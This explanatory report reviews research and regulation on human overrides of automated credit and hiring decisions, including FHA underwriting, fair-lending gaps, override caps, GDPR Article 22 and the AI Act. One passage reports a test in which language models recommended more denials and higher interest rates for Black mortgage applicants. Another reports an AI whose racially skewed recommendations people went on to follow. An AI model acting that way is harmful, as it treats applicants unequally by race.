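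Johnson and Tzur-Ilan challenge part of this reasoning. They compare the first lenders to use Loan Prospector, which applied new statistical rules, with the first to use Desktop Underwriter, which still applied the old ones. Lenders generally chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the choice probably had little to do with their borrowers. Because both groups had automated, the comparison separates the effect of the new rules from the effect of using software.

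Within the same ZIP code, lenders using Loan Prospector made about 10% more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. The increase occurred across the income distribution, so looser rules can increase lending without lowering *β*. House prices rose by a further 1.8% over three years for each standard deviation increase in these lenders' market share.

This weakens the argument that growth at all income levels points to optimism rather than looser standards. It doesn't show that automation caused the whole boom. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest only that automation could have contributed to its early stages. Securitization and misreported incomes were also changing the market by the mid-2000s.

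Automation shortened the time from application to closing by only about four days, so lenders seem to have gained more from the new rules than from faster processing.

### When the FHA required a person

The FHA has its own model, the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, which takes more than 100 facts about an application and returns "accept" or "refer". In April 2013, the agency began requiring manual underwriting for anyone with a credit score below 620 whose debt payments exceeded 43% of income, whatever the model would have recommended. It lifted the requirement in August 2016. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang) compares loans from the 12 months before and after that change.

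Before August 2016, loans above the 43% limit made up 8% to 9% of FHA loans to borrowers with scores below 620. Five months later, they made up nearly 37%. Some of these borrowers would otherwise have taken out smaller loans to stay within the limit. To find out how much lending grew overall, Gao and colleagues assumed that debt ratios among low-score borrowers would otherwise have changed as they did among higher-score borrowers, whom the rule didn't affect. They estimate that the number of loans to low-score borrowers rose by 10.3%.

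Among borrowers with similar debt ratios, the share who fell 90 days behind within two years showed no detectable rise. Defaults were common enough to study, since about 14% of the low-score borrowers above the limit fell that far behind. The result was the same in counties where unemployment rose most.

The FHA still took on more risk, because more of its loans now went to people with low credit scores and high debts. Gao and colleagues calculate that this raised its overall delinquency rate by 1.6%, from about 5.9% to 6.0% of loans. To cover the cost, the agency would have to charge every borrower about $36 more a year on a $200,000 loan.

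Lenders also turned down fewer of the affected applicants. This estimate is less certain because the application data didn't include credit scores, so the researchers used the share of people with low scores in each county instead. But the drop in rejections appeared within individual lenders. Lenders that had already been making such loans also made 81% of them after the change, so new lenders can't explain most of the growth. The software doesn't seem to have simply relieved overworked underwriters either, since lending grew by about 12% where lenders were less busy and 5% where they were busier.

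Gao and colleagues consider two explanations more likely. The extra information underwriters collected may have added little to what was already in the model. Lenders may also have worried that the FHA would penalize them for a bad loan their own staff had approved, and felt safer when the agency's model had approved the loan. Lending grew more at banks than at other lenders, which fits the second explanation if banks worry more about regulators.

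An underwriter who fears a penalty may refuse a loan she believes is good, so her refusals are a poor measure of her judgment. Many smaller lenders refuse to do manual underwriting at all because the loans are harder to sell, according to Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders*. At those lenders, a rule that requires human review of an application has the same effect as a rule that rejects it.

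If manual review had been keeping out many bad risks, the loans made without it should have gone bad more often. Borrowers who moved above the 43% limit to get a bigger loan may have been safer than the usual borrowers there, which would have hidden a worse record among newly approved borrowers. Gao and colleagues adjusted for income and loan size, which should remove some of this effect. Rahman (2024) also found that lifting restrictions on automated evaluation in a major underwriting system increased access to credit with no noticeable effect on risk.

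These results seem to conflict with Berg's study of another mortgage lender, where risk managers cut defaults by more than half. But those managers provided a check on the bank's sales staff. At the FHA, the alternative to manual review was a model that had already assessed the borrower's risk, so underwriters had less to add. The model also continued to refer applications it couldn't approve to underwriters, so the FHA results don't establish what would happen without human review.

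In March 2019, the FHA again required lenders to manually underwrite some applications that combined a low credit score with high debts (Brooks 2019, *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans*). This restored only part of the old rule, and Gao and colleagues found that it had little effect on lending to borrowers with scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income.

### The rules in late 2026

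Fannie Mae (2025) removed its minimum credit score of 620 for new applications to Desktop Underwriter starting November 16, 2025. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). A borrower with a score of 610 can therefore qualify if the whole application passes the software's assessment.

Lenders still have to request credit scores for every borrower, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge higher fees on loans to people with lower scores, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). FHA loans need manual underwriting when the software returns a "refer" or when FHA rules override an automated approval.

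It is hard to say how many mortgages lenders underwrite manually. The closest figure is from Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, who report that lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's automated system to underwrite about two-thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023. Some of the other third were also automated, since some lenders have their own software.

The role of machine learning is also unclear, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have long kept the details of their models secret. Gao and colleagues studied a version of the FHA's scorecard that was introduced in 2012 and based on machine learning. But they cite anecdotal evidence that it may be a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. If so, it may not differ much from the scoring models of the 1990s.

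## Effects of discretion on race, gender and income gaps

Manual review of FHA loans seems to have turned away borrowers who were no riskier than those it approved. A separate question is whether discretion hurts some groups more than others. One view is that it allows prejudice to affect decisions, because an officer can be lenient with applicants she likes, while a cutoff is the same for everyone. The opposing view is that discretion corrects scores that are unfair to a group or less accurate for it. For example, many low-income applicants have paid rent on time for years, but scores often leave that out.

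### Gaps in treatment and gaps in outcomes

A firm creates a gap in treatment when it handles otherwise alike applicants from different groups differently, while a gap in outcomes is a difference in the share of each group that gets the loan or job, whatever the reason.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) distinguishes the legal terms disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of race or ethnicity. It includes judging individuals by their group's average, even without dislike of the group. Disparate impact means using a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group and that the lender can't justify as a business necessity.

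Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 from group A and 60 from group B score above the cutoff. Applicants below the cutoff are equally risky in both groups. The table shows what happens when officers make different low-side overrides:

| Whom officers approve below the cutoff | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap in outcomes | Gap in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
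| Nobody | 80 | 60 | 20 points | No |
| Half of each group | 90 | 80 | 10 points | No |
| Half of group A, a quarter of group B | 90 | 70 | 20 points | Yes |

Overrides can therefore favor one group without changing the gap in outcomes, or treat both groups alike and cut that gap in half.

Automated decisions can also treat applicants unequally. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes a test in which language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The underwriting software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA can't use race or neighborhood.

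### How mortgage lenders depart from the software

Bhutta and colleagues compared that software's recommendations with lenders' decisions on nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. The table shows how much more often each group was turned down than white applicants, in percentage points. For the software, this means that it did not recommend approval:

| | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants | Asian applicants |
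|---|---|---|---|
| Software's recommendations | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Lenders' decisions | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' decisions, same recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' decisions, same recommendation and similar finances | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The gap in outcomes between Black and white applicants would have been almost as large if lenders had followed the software. But lenders often overrode it, in ways that favored white applicants. The paper's averages imply that they denied about 11% of the Black applicants the software had recommended, compared with 6% of the white ones. They approved roughly 40% of the Black applicants it hadn't recommended and 50% of the white ones. Because the software had recommended a smaller share of Black applicants, these approvals still helped a larger share of all Black applicants than of all white applicants, which offset much of the effect of the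 unequal override rates.

Most of the difference in overrides disappears once the comparison also accounts for credit scores, debts, down payments, the lender and other recorded facts. The remaining gap is 2 points, far below the roughly 8 points that a study of lending in the early 1990s found for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Even those 2 points may not all be unequal treatment, since lenders also consider facts that the researchers couldn't see, such as savings. The software uses savings too, and it was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants who looked the same in the data. Since it can't use race, Black applicants must have been weaker on something missing from the data. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, this difference was close to zero, so it explains less of their gaps.

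Bhutta and colleagues also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they denied white applicants with similar finances. The unexplained gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants was 0.7 percentage points at the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points at the strictest third. A lender that demands six months of savings will turn away more people from whichever group has less saved, even if it applies the rule evenly. Stricter lenders' loans also went bad less often, which suggests that their extra requirements served a purpose.

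But prejudice could produce the same pattern. If every lender denied Black applicants 20% more often than similar white ones, the gap would be 1 percentage point at a lender that denies 5% of white applicants and 3 points at one that denies 15%. The test makes unrecorded risk a plausible explanation but doesn't rule out unequal treatment. In the version published in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues say such risk explains at least part of the remaining gap.

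### Loan officers at the end of the month

An applicant's chances may also depend on how hard a loan officer works to get the application through. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026) found in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* that mortgage applications arrive steadily through the month, but about half of all loans close in its last week. At the start of the month, lenders approved Black applicants 2.4 percentage points less often than white applicants with similar recorded finances. By the end of the month, the gap was about zero.

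Loan officers often have monthly targets. The gap narrowed by 3 to 3.3 points among officers who had made relatively few loans in previous months, and by a similar amount at firms more likely to lose staff who perform poorly. Black borrowers report more paperwork problems, which take effort to fix, so an officer who badly needs another loan may do work that she would have skipped two weeks earlier.

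In the New England pilot, paying officers for volume led to worse loans. Here, by contrast, loans made to Black applicants in the last week of the month were relatively less likely to default. This suggests lenders had been losing good borrowers earlier in the month, and that pressure to lend can offset an officer's neglect.

The timing of closings could explain some of the pattern, however. The data show when an approved loan closed, but not when the lender approved it. If paperwork problems delay Black borrowers' closings, their approvals will be missing from the early figures and will raise the later ones, even if no decision changes. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' own reasons for closing late, such as saving on prepaid interest, explain less than half of the narrowing. That estimate doesn't measure how much of the narrowing comes from delays in processing the loan.

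An earlier version of the study drew a stronger conclusion. According to Bhutta and colleagues, it attributed at least half of a 7-point gap in denials to disparate treatment, without adjusting for credit scores, debts or down payments.

### Automation and loans to Black-owned firms

The Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government created during the pandemic, offers a cleaner test of the argument that discretion lets loan officers use their insight into who will repay. Private lenders decided which small businesses to serve, but the government guaranteed the loans, so that insight was worth little to the lenders.

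*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. An earlier draft, *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, puts the gap between Black-owned and other firms in the use of these lenders at 12.1 percentage points, after adjusting for location, industry, loan size and other factors. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (NBER, 2021) reports that Black-owned firms were least likely to get loans from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgment was most likely to matter.

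Howell and colleagues say automation helped because it made small loans worth processing, let banks serve more distant customers and removed human bias. Only the last reason involves prejudice. If Black-owned firms tended to ask for smaller loans, a bank that refused every loan under $20,000 because of the paperwork would have turned away many of them, even if its officers were fair. Howell and colleagues also report that differences in application behavior, existing bank relationships, firm performance and fraud can't fully explain their findings.

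The mortgage data don't show the same benefit. Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was about 2 points larger at online mortgage lenders than at others. Online lenders automate much of the application process but still set their own requirements.

### A custom score that denied more low-income applicants

A score can widen a gap through the facts it includes. Collins, Harvey and Nigro, in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, studied 2,266 applications for home-improvement loans at one bank in 1996. The bank used both a credit bureau score and its own custom score. Collins and colleagues calculated who would have been denied under different methods, keeping the total number of denials about the same:

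| Method | How much more often lower-income applicants were denied |
|---|---|
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 points |
| Credit bureau score alone | 11.4 points |
| Custom score alone | 30.8 points |
| Model of a human underwriter | 13.0 points |
| Model using the custom score's ten factors | 24.7 points |
| The same model without three of those factors | 14.4 points |

They conclude that human judgment produces smaller income gaps than a custom score. But their "judgmental" underwriter was a formula that combined the bureau score with past credit problems and whether the applicant was already a customer. The bank's actual decisions produced a much larger income gap than the formula did.

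The study is more informative about the factors used in the score. Collins and colleagues removed income, the applicant's highest credit limit and the number of inquiries from finance companies, which low-income borrowers use more. Without these three factors, the scoring model produced a gap nearly as small as the hypothetical human decision-maker's. The study has no repayment data, so it can't show whether the factors predicted default well enough to justify the extra denials.

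### How a job test can leave minority hiring unchanged

Employers have worried that job tests will reduce minority hiring, because minority applicants score lower on average. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examined this concern at a retail company whose 1,363 stores added a personality test to their interviews over a year.

The working paper *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004) reports that Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on a job test, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. Yet the racial mix of new hires barely changed with testing. Workers hired with the test stayed about 12% longer on average. The gain was roughly 23 days for both Black and white workers and about 13 days for Hispanic workers, though this difference could be due to chance.

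This is possible because managers were already judging applicants before the test arrived. In Autor and Scarborough's model, a manager estimates an applicant's ability as

(*w*₀ × group average + *w*₁ × interview + *w*₂ × test) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂)

where each weight is larger when that source of information is more precise. Without the test, *w*₂ is zero.

Suppose one group of applicants would stay in the job 160 days on average. If interviews and the test are both accurate on average, the manager's estimates for the group will also average 160 days, with or without the test. The test changes which members of the group look promising. Managers can then replace weaker Black and white hires with stronger applicants of the same race, so productivity rises while the racial mix stays about the same.

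Black hiring should have changed if the test and the interviews had different biases. If interviewers had underrated Black applicants and the test had not, Black hiring should have risen. If interviewers had favored them, it should have fallen, and the Black workers who were hired should have gained more in tenure than white workers. Neither happened, and Autor and Scarborough conclude that both methods were probably unbiased.

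"Unbiased" has a narrow meaning here. The manager in the model uses the group average, so she gives a Black applicant a lower estimate than a white applicant with the same interview and test result. That is disparate treatment even if the averages are correct. The conclusion also depends on tenure being a fair measure of ability, though some workers may leave early because of how a store treats them. The company didn't record applications by race before it introduced the test, so Autor and Scarborough had to assume that the mix of applicants stayed stable.

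### Recruiters who can correct a recommendation, or copy it

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, chose more women than its algorithm did. For each of 58,765 jobs, the algorithm recommended 100 people from the company's CV database. Recruiters could check the list before searching for themselves, or skip it.

Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the database who were selected by the share of men who were, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the algorithm's top choices, 0.81 for people contacted by recruiters who skipped its list, and 0.85 for those contacted by recruiters who checked it. They conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists.

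But recruiters decided which lists to check, partly based on the job's industry and difficulty. The algorithm's ratio was 0.71 for the jobs where they checked its list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose any candidates, and the combined process was ahead by only 0.04. The evidence is stronger that recruiters who checked the algorithm's list chose more women from it than the ranking alone would have, raising the ratio to 0.79.

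These ratios measure outcomes, so they could fall below 1 even if recruiters treated men and women alike, for example if Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, which limits how far recruiters could favor either gender.

Employers can't assume that human review will protect applicants from a biased recommendation. *BiasLab* (2026) summarizes a study by Wilson and co-authors, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which people saw recommendations from an AI that favored candidates of some races. They chose the favored candidates up to 90% of the time. Without AI advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. The participants seem to have had no prejudice to begin with and to have picked it up from the recommendations.

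### Why a balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring

Some employers use an algorithm to shortlist equal numbers of men and women, then let a manager choose whom to hire. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that a manager with no gender bias can still hire unequal numbers of men and women from such a shortlist.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, with the same spread of ability, and the algorithm shortlists the best ten of each. The shortlist reaches further down among the women, taking the top third of them but only the top seventh of the men. If the manager rates people exactly as the algorithm does and hires ten, she will hire about seven men and three women, as she would have without the balanced shortlist. If her ratings are unrelated to the algorithm's, she will hire about five of each.

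Parasurama and Ipeirotis used nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology companies to estimate how closely the two sets of ratings agree. They then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. In the simulations, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the first interview. For engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

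They suggest shortlisting men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this increased the number of women hired with little loss of quality. But the simulations rely on models that estimate managers' ratings from résumés, and the model of managers' decisions was only moderately accurate.

### When one vendor screens for many employers

Replacing many managers with one vendor's algorithms can also cause the same people to be rejected repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games.

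Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of adverse impact, a gap in outcomes large enough to investigate, but their guidelines apply to each job separately. About 11% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

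Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

In an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to large American companies, rejections by different employers looked independent. This seems to favor human discretion, since an applicant whom one manager underrates may impress the next. Cowgill's nontraditional candidates benefited from similar inconsistency among screeners. But the earlier study's applicants were invented, so they probably differed less in quality than real ones do. Good managers would also agree in rejecting someone poorly suited to every job they applied for.

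### Which studies separate the override from the score

Bhutta and colleagues come closest to isolating overrides because they observe both a recommendation and a decision for each applicant. Their main difficulty is that lenders know things the data don't show. Kaya and Bogers can compare the algorithm's list with recruiters' choices from it, but their comparison of the whole process with and without AI depends on which jobs recruiters chose to check. Wilson and co-authors isolate how a biased recommendation influences people.

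Howell and colleagues and Autor and Scarborough compare whole systems before and after a change. Collins and colleagues mostly compare formulas, Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulate managers' choices, and the pymetrics data cover only the algorithm. Giacoletti and colleagues study changes in loan officers' incentives while the software stays the same. This comes closer to measuring discretion, but it also captures how much effort officers put into an application.

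None of these studies randomly assigns the power to override a score. A trial that did would need repayment or job performance data for each group to test whether overrides correct an unfair score. If Black applicants whom officers approve below the cutoff repay more often than the score predicts, while similar white applicants repay as predicted, the officers may be correcting an error in the score. The same pattern could also appear if officers picked out the safest Black applicants or held Black applicants to a stricter standard than white applicants, so the lender would have to check for both before concluding that the score underrates Black applicants in general.

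## How firms and regulators limit and monitor overrides

Firms that allow overrides usually limit who can make them and how often, or record each one and check later how it turned out. Bank regulators in the US and Europe have encouraged both practices, although the US agencies withdrew much of their written guidance on overrides in 2026.

### Reason codes, senior approval and second reviews

A reason code is a label that a loan officer picks when making an override, so that the bank can later compare how different kinds of override performed. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), an OCC bulletin for national banks, distinguishes three kinds. A policy override follows a special rule management made for certain applications. An informational override relies on a fact the score leaves out, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override relies on a "gut feeling".

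Reason codes for overrides are meant to make it harder to pass off a favor as a judgment about risk. They can only do this if they are specific, and FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends removing vague ones such as "miscellaneous".

The evidence on reason codes is mixed. Officers at the Spanish bank that Reynal-Querol and Montalvo studied had to choose a reason from a list, and they still approved most of the applications the system advised against. They usually cited possible future business, which nobody could check at the time. At the Chinese lender that brought its officers back, specific comments, such as an explanation of a lawsuit, were associated with better decisions. A bank may therefore learn more by asking officers for a fact that a colleague could verify than for a category.

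A bank can also set approval limits by seniority. For example, an officer might be able to approve applicants up to 10 points below the cutoff and a branch manager up to 30, with lower scores going to head office. In the San Francisco Fed collection, Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, argues for giving this authority to a few senior people, because similar applicants are more likely to be treated differently when more staff can make exceptions. But senior staff rarely meet the applicant, and Filomeni and colleagues' results suggest that some soft information is lost when applications are passed up to them.

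A second person can review low-side overrides to stop bad loans, or review rejections to find good applicants whom the score or the first officer missed. The evidence is stronger for reviewing low-side overrides. Risk managers in Berg's study cut defaults sharply, although loan officers in Brown and colleagues' study inflated their ratings when they expected a review.

The evidence on reviews of rejected applications comes mostly from lenders themselves. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank describes a committee that met weekly to reconsider every mortgage denial to a minority applicant. He reports that the bank denied African American applicants 25% less often than lenders in its home market did overall. But the bank also had lending targets for each neighborhood and an outreach program, so the committee may not have caused the difference. Reviewing only minority applicants' denials also risks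 unequal treatment by race, which a lender could avoid by reviewing all denials. Stein complains that review programs in general often just confirm the original decision.

### Caps and the 10% guideline

A cap limits the share of decisions that can be overrides, to keep the score cutoff meaningful. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, warns in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cutoff.

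Banks set their own caps on overrides. According to a post in *Pricing and UW exception management for FL purpose*, a discussion on a bankers' forum, a bank switching to automated underwriting allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides for six months. It then compared the results with its expectations and lowered the caps to 10% and 5%. The method is sensible, though one anonymous bank's experience is weak evidence.

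Unlike Frankel's floor on the average score, a cap ignores how far an applicant falls below the cutoff. It can also hide discretion, because officers may change an applicant's inputs or, as Dan Immergluck warns in the San Francisco Fed collection, a lender may leave the exceptions to its brokers and report almost none itself. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* lists both very few and very many exceptions as warning signs for examiners, though the reason it gives for a lack of exceptions is that the bank's policy may be too general to set clear limits.

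The best-known cap on overrides is 10%, and many lenders have mistaken it for a regulation. It was already circulating by December 1999, when the newsletter Compliance Action (1999) answered a reader who had heard that examiners look for discrimination once a lender overrides more than 10% of its scores. The newsletter replied that this was "the word on the street" about examiners, at least at the OCC, but was not in the written examination procedures. It suggested that lenders start an audit at 5% or less and look for patterns by branch and officer.

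The 10% guideline was a reported practice of examiners, not a law or a written rule, and its origin is unclear. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC told banks to set their own maximum and gave no figure. It also mentioned that the manuals sold with scoring models prescribed a reasonable level, so the 10% could have come from a vendor.

The denominator for the 10% guideline is also unclear. Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications, 60 above the cutoff and 40 below. She refuses 3 of the 60 and approves 6 of the 40. Overrides make up 9% of her decisions, just within the guideline, but her low-side rate, as the OCC defines it, is 6 out of 40, or 15%.

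Some banks lowered their override rates further by replacing the cutoff score with a band, such as 190 to 210, and excluding applicants who scored within it from the count. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended measuring overrides from the top of the band.

### A monthly report on two officers

A count of overrides doesn't show whether they were good decisions, so a bank also has to track the overridden loans separately. Suppose two officers, Hall and Webb, both had the month just described. Their December 2026 report also covers the low-side overrides they made during 2025, all of which are now at least a year old:

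| | Hall | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| **This month** | | |
| All overrides | 9% | 9% |
| Low-side rate | 15% | 15% |
| High-side rate | 5% | 5% |
| Most common reason for low-side overrides | Documented illness | Officer's judgment |
| **Low-side overrides from 2025** | | |
| Loans | 72 | 72 |
| Defaults the score predicted | 11 (15%) | 11 (15%) |
| Defaults within a year | 5 (7%) | 14 (19%) |
| Profit, if the other loans are repaid | $22,000 | −$68,000 |

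The profit figures use the same gains and losses per loan as the earlier examples, so the bank breaks even at a 10% default rate. A cap would treat the two officers alike, although the bank gained from Hall's overrides and lost heavily on Webb's.

The bank should still allow for luck. If Hall chose no better than the score predicted, she would have five or fewer defaults only about 3% of the time, so she probably knows something useful. Her overrides are less certain to be profitable in the long run, because an officer whose loans default at the break-even rate of 10% would do as well about a quarter of the time. Webb's 14 defaults are not clearly worse than the score predicted. But if his true default rate were 10%, he would have 14 or more only about 1% of the time, so his overrides are very likely losing money.

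The bank could reasonably leave Hall alone and require a second signature for Webb. It should also look at what Hall is doing right. Regulators advised, in model-risk guidance that the FDIC adopted in 2017, that overrides which consistently improve results are often a sign that the model needs revision. If documented illness keeps explaining missed payments that don't recur, the bank could include documented illness in the score.

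Compliance Action recommended a cruder test. If loans that the system would have denied make up a disproportionate share of those in collection, it argued, the system is working and the loan officer's judgment is not. But loans below the cutoff should default more often than others even when an officer chooses them well. Hall's loans made money, yet they would fail this test at a bank whose ordinary loans default at 4%.

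The report has no results for the 36 applicants above the cutoff whom each officer refused in 2025. FICO suggests that a lender with many high-side overrides (refusals of applicants above the cutoff) approve a small portion of those applicants to see how the loans perform. One officer's refusals are too few for this, but a bank with 20 such officers would have 720 a year, and approving a random tenth would give it 72 outcomes to learn from.

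Showing officers their own results may help those who make honest mistakes, but it would do little to deter those who do favors. Hoffman and colleagues suggest it for hiring managers but didn't test it.

### American rules on overrides in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, religion and several other characteristics, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Neither bans overrides or limits their number, but a lender that makes them unevenly risks violating both. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, gives the example of an officer who overrides a denial for a 37-year-old white man he feels he knows, but might not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score.

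The OCC's 1997 bulletin explained how its examiners would look for discrimination in overrides. If the score alone decides, two applicants with different scores are not similarly situated, so different results aren't disparate treatment. Once staff can override the score, examiners may compare, for instance, white applicants approved by override with minority applicants who scored about the same and were denied. The federal agencies' joint fair-lending procedures from 2009 list high override rates and unclear guidance on exceptions among the risk factors for discrimination in underwriting.

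Overrides also affect the explanation a lender owes an applicant. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that denies an applicant whose score passed must give the reasons its staff relied on and can't list weak points from the score instead. This kind of denial, called a high-side override, is therefore hard to explain lawfully when it is based on a hunch.

Federal policy on disparate impact has changed quickly. The OCC stopped examining banks for it in July 2025 (Alix, *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*, 2025), and the FDIC did the same a month later (Reg Report, *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’*, 2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, then removed the regulation's version of disparate impact, the "effects test", effective July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes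 to Regulation B*, 2026). Two days later, it updated its examination procedures to match (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

Federal lending rules still ban disparate treatment, so a bank now faces more legal risk from uneven overrides than from a score that rejects more of one group. That may tempt banks to stop allowing overrides, which would not necessarily help minority applicants. In the San Francisco Fed collection, Stanley Longhofer argues that minority applicants are more likely to be in the "Maybe" pile, so ending overrides would hurt them most if lenders denied everyone in that pile.

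Lenders may still face disparate impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* points out that the effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that law in 2015.

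The guidance on models has become looser as well. On April 17, 2026, the OCC rescinded the 1997 bulletin and the 2011 model-risk guidance (the version the FDIC later adopted), according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the 2011 guidance, regulators had told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. The monitoring section of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the three agencies issued jointly, doesn't mention overrides. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's list of rescinded documents doesn't include its *Installment Lending* handbook, which has formulas for override rates.

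### European rules on overriding internal ratings

European rules are stricter for banks that use their own ratings to calculate how much capital they need. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override the inputs or outputs of a rating and who can approve it. They must also analyze how loans with overridden ratings perform, including those overridden by each staff member.

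The article covers a model's inputs as well as its outputs, so it also applies to an officer who changes an input figure instead of overriding the rating. Other regulators have similar rules. The Central Bank of Bahrain, for example, requires banks to monitor cases where staff overrode a model's rating, excluded variables or altered inputs, and to track the performance of overrides separately.

These rules protect the bank's solvency more than its applicants, since wrongful refusals leave no loans to analyze.

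### The right to a human decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing an online credit application is one of the law's examples. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

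Lenders could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the score recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So giving an officer the formal power to override is not enough to avoid Article 22 if a low score leads to refusal in almost every case.

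In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the employer or lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to reconsider every application.

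These duties don't apply to hiring or credit yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists hiring tools and credit scoring among the affected systems. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

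### American hiring law and *Mobley v. Workday*

US federal law gives job applicants no general right to a human decision, and state and city rules treat human discretion differently. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to notify applicants, but it doesn't require human review. New York City requires bias audits only for tools that substantially assist or replace a manager's discretion, so an employer that gives its managers real freedom to ignore a score may not need an audit.

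California's privacy rules come closest to defining a real human review. From January 1, 2027, companies covered by the rules have extra duties when they make important decisions, including hiring, without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the algorithm's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

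In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that the screening tools Workday supplies to employers discriminated against him and other applicants. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted preliminary certification, which let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. The deadline to join was March 7, 2026, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from one of the law firms bringing the case.

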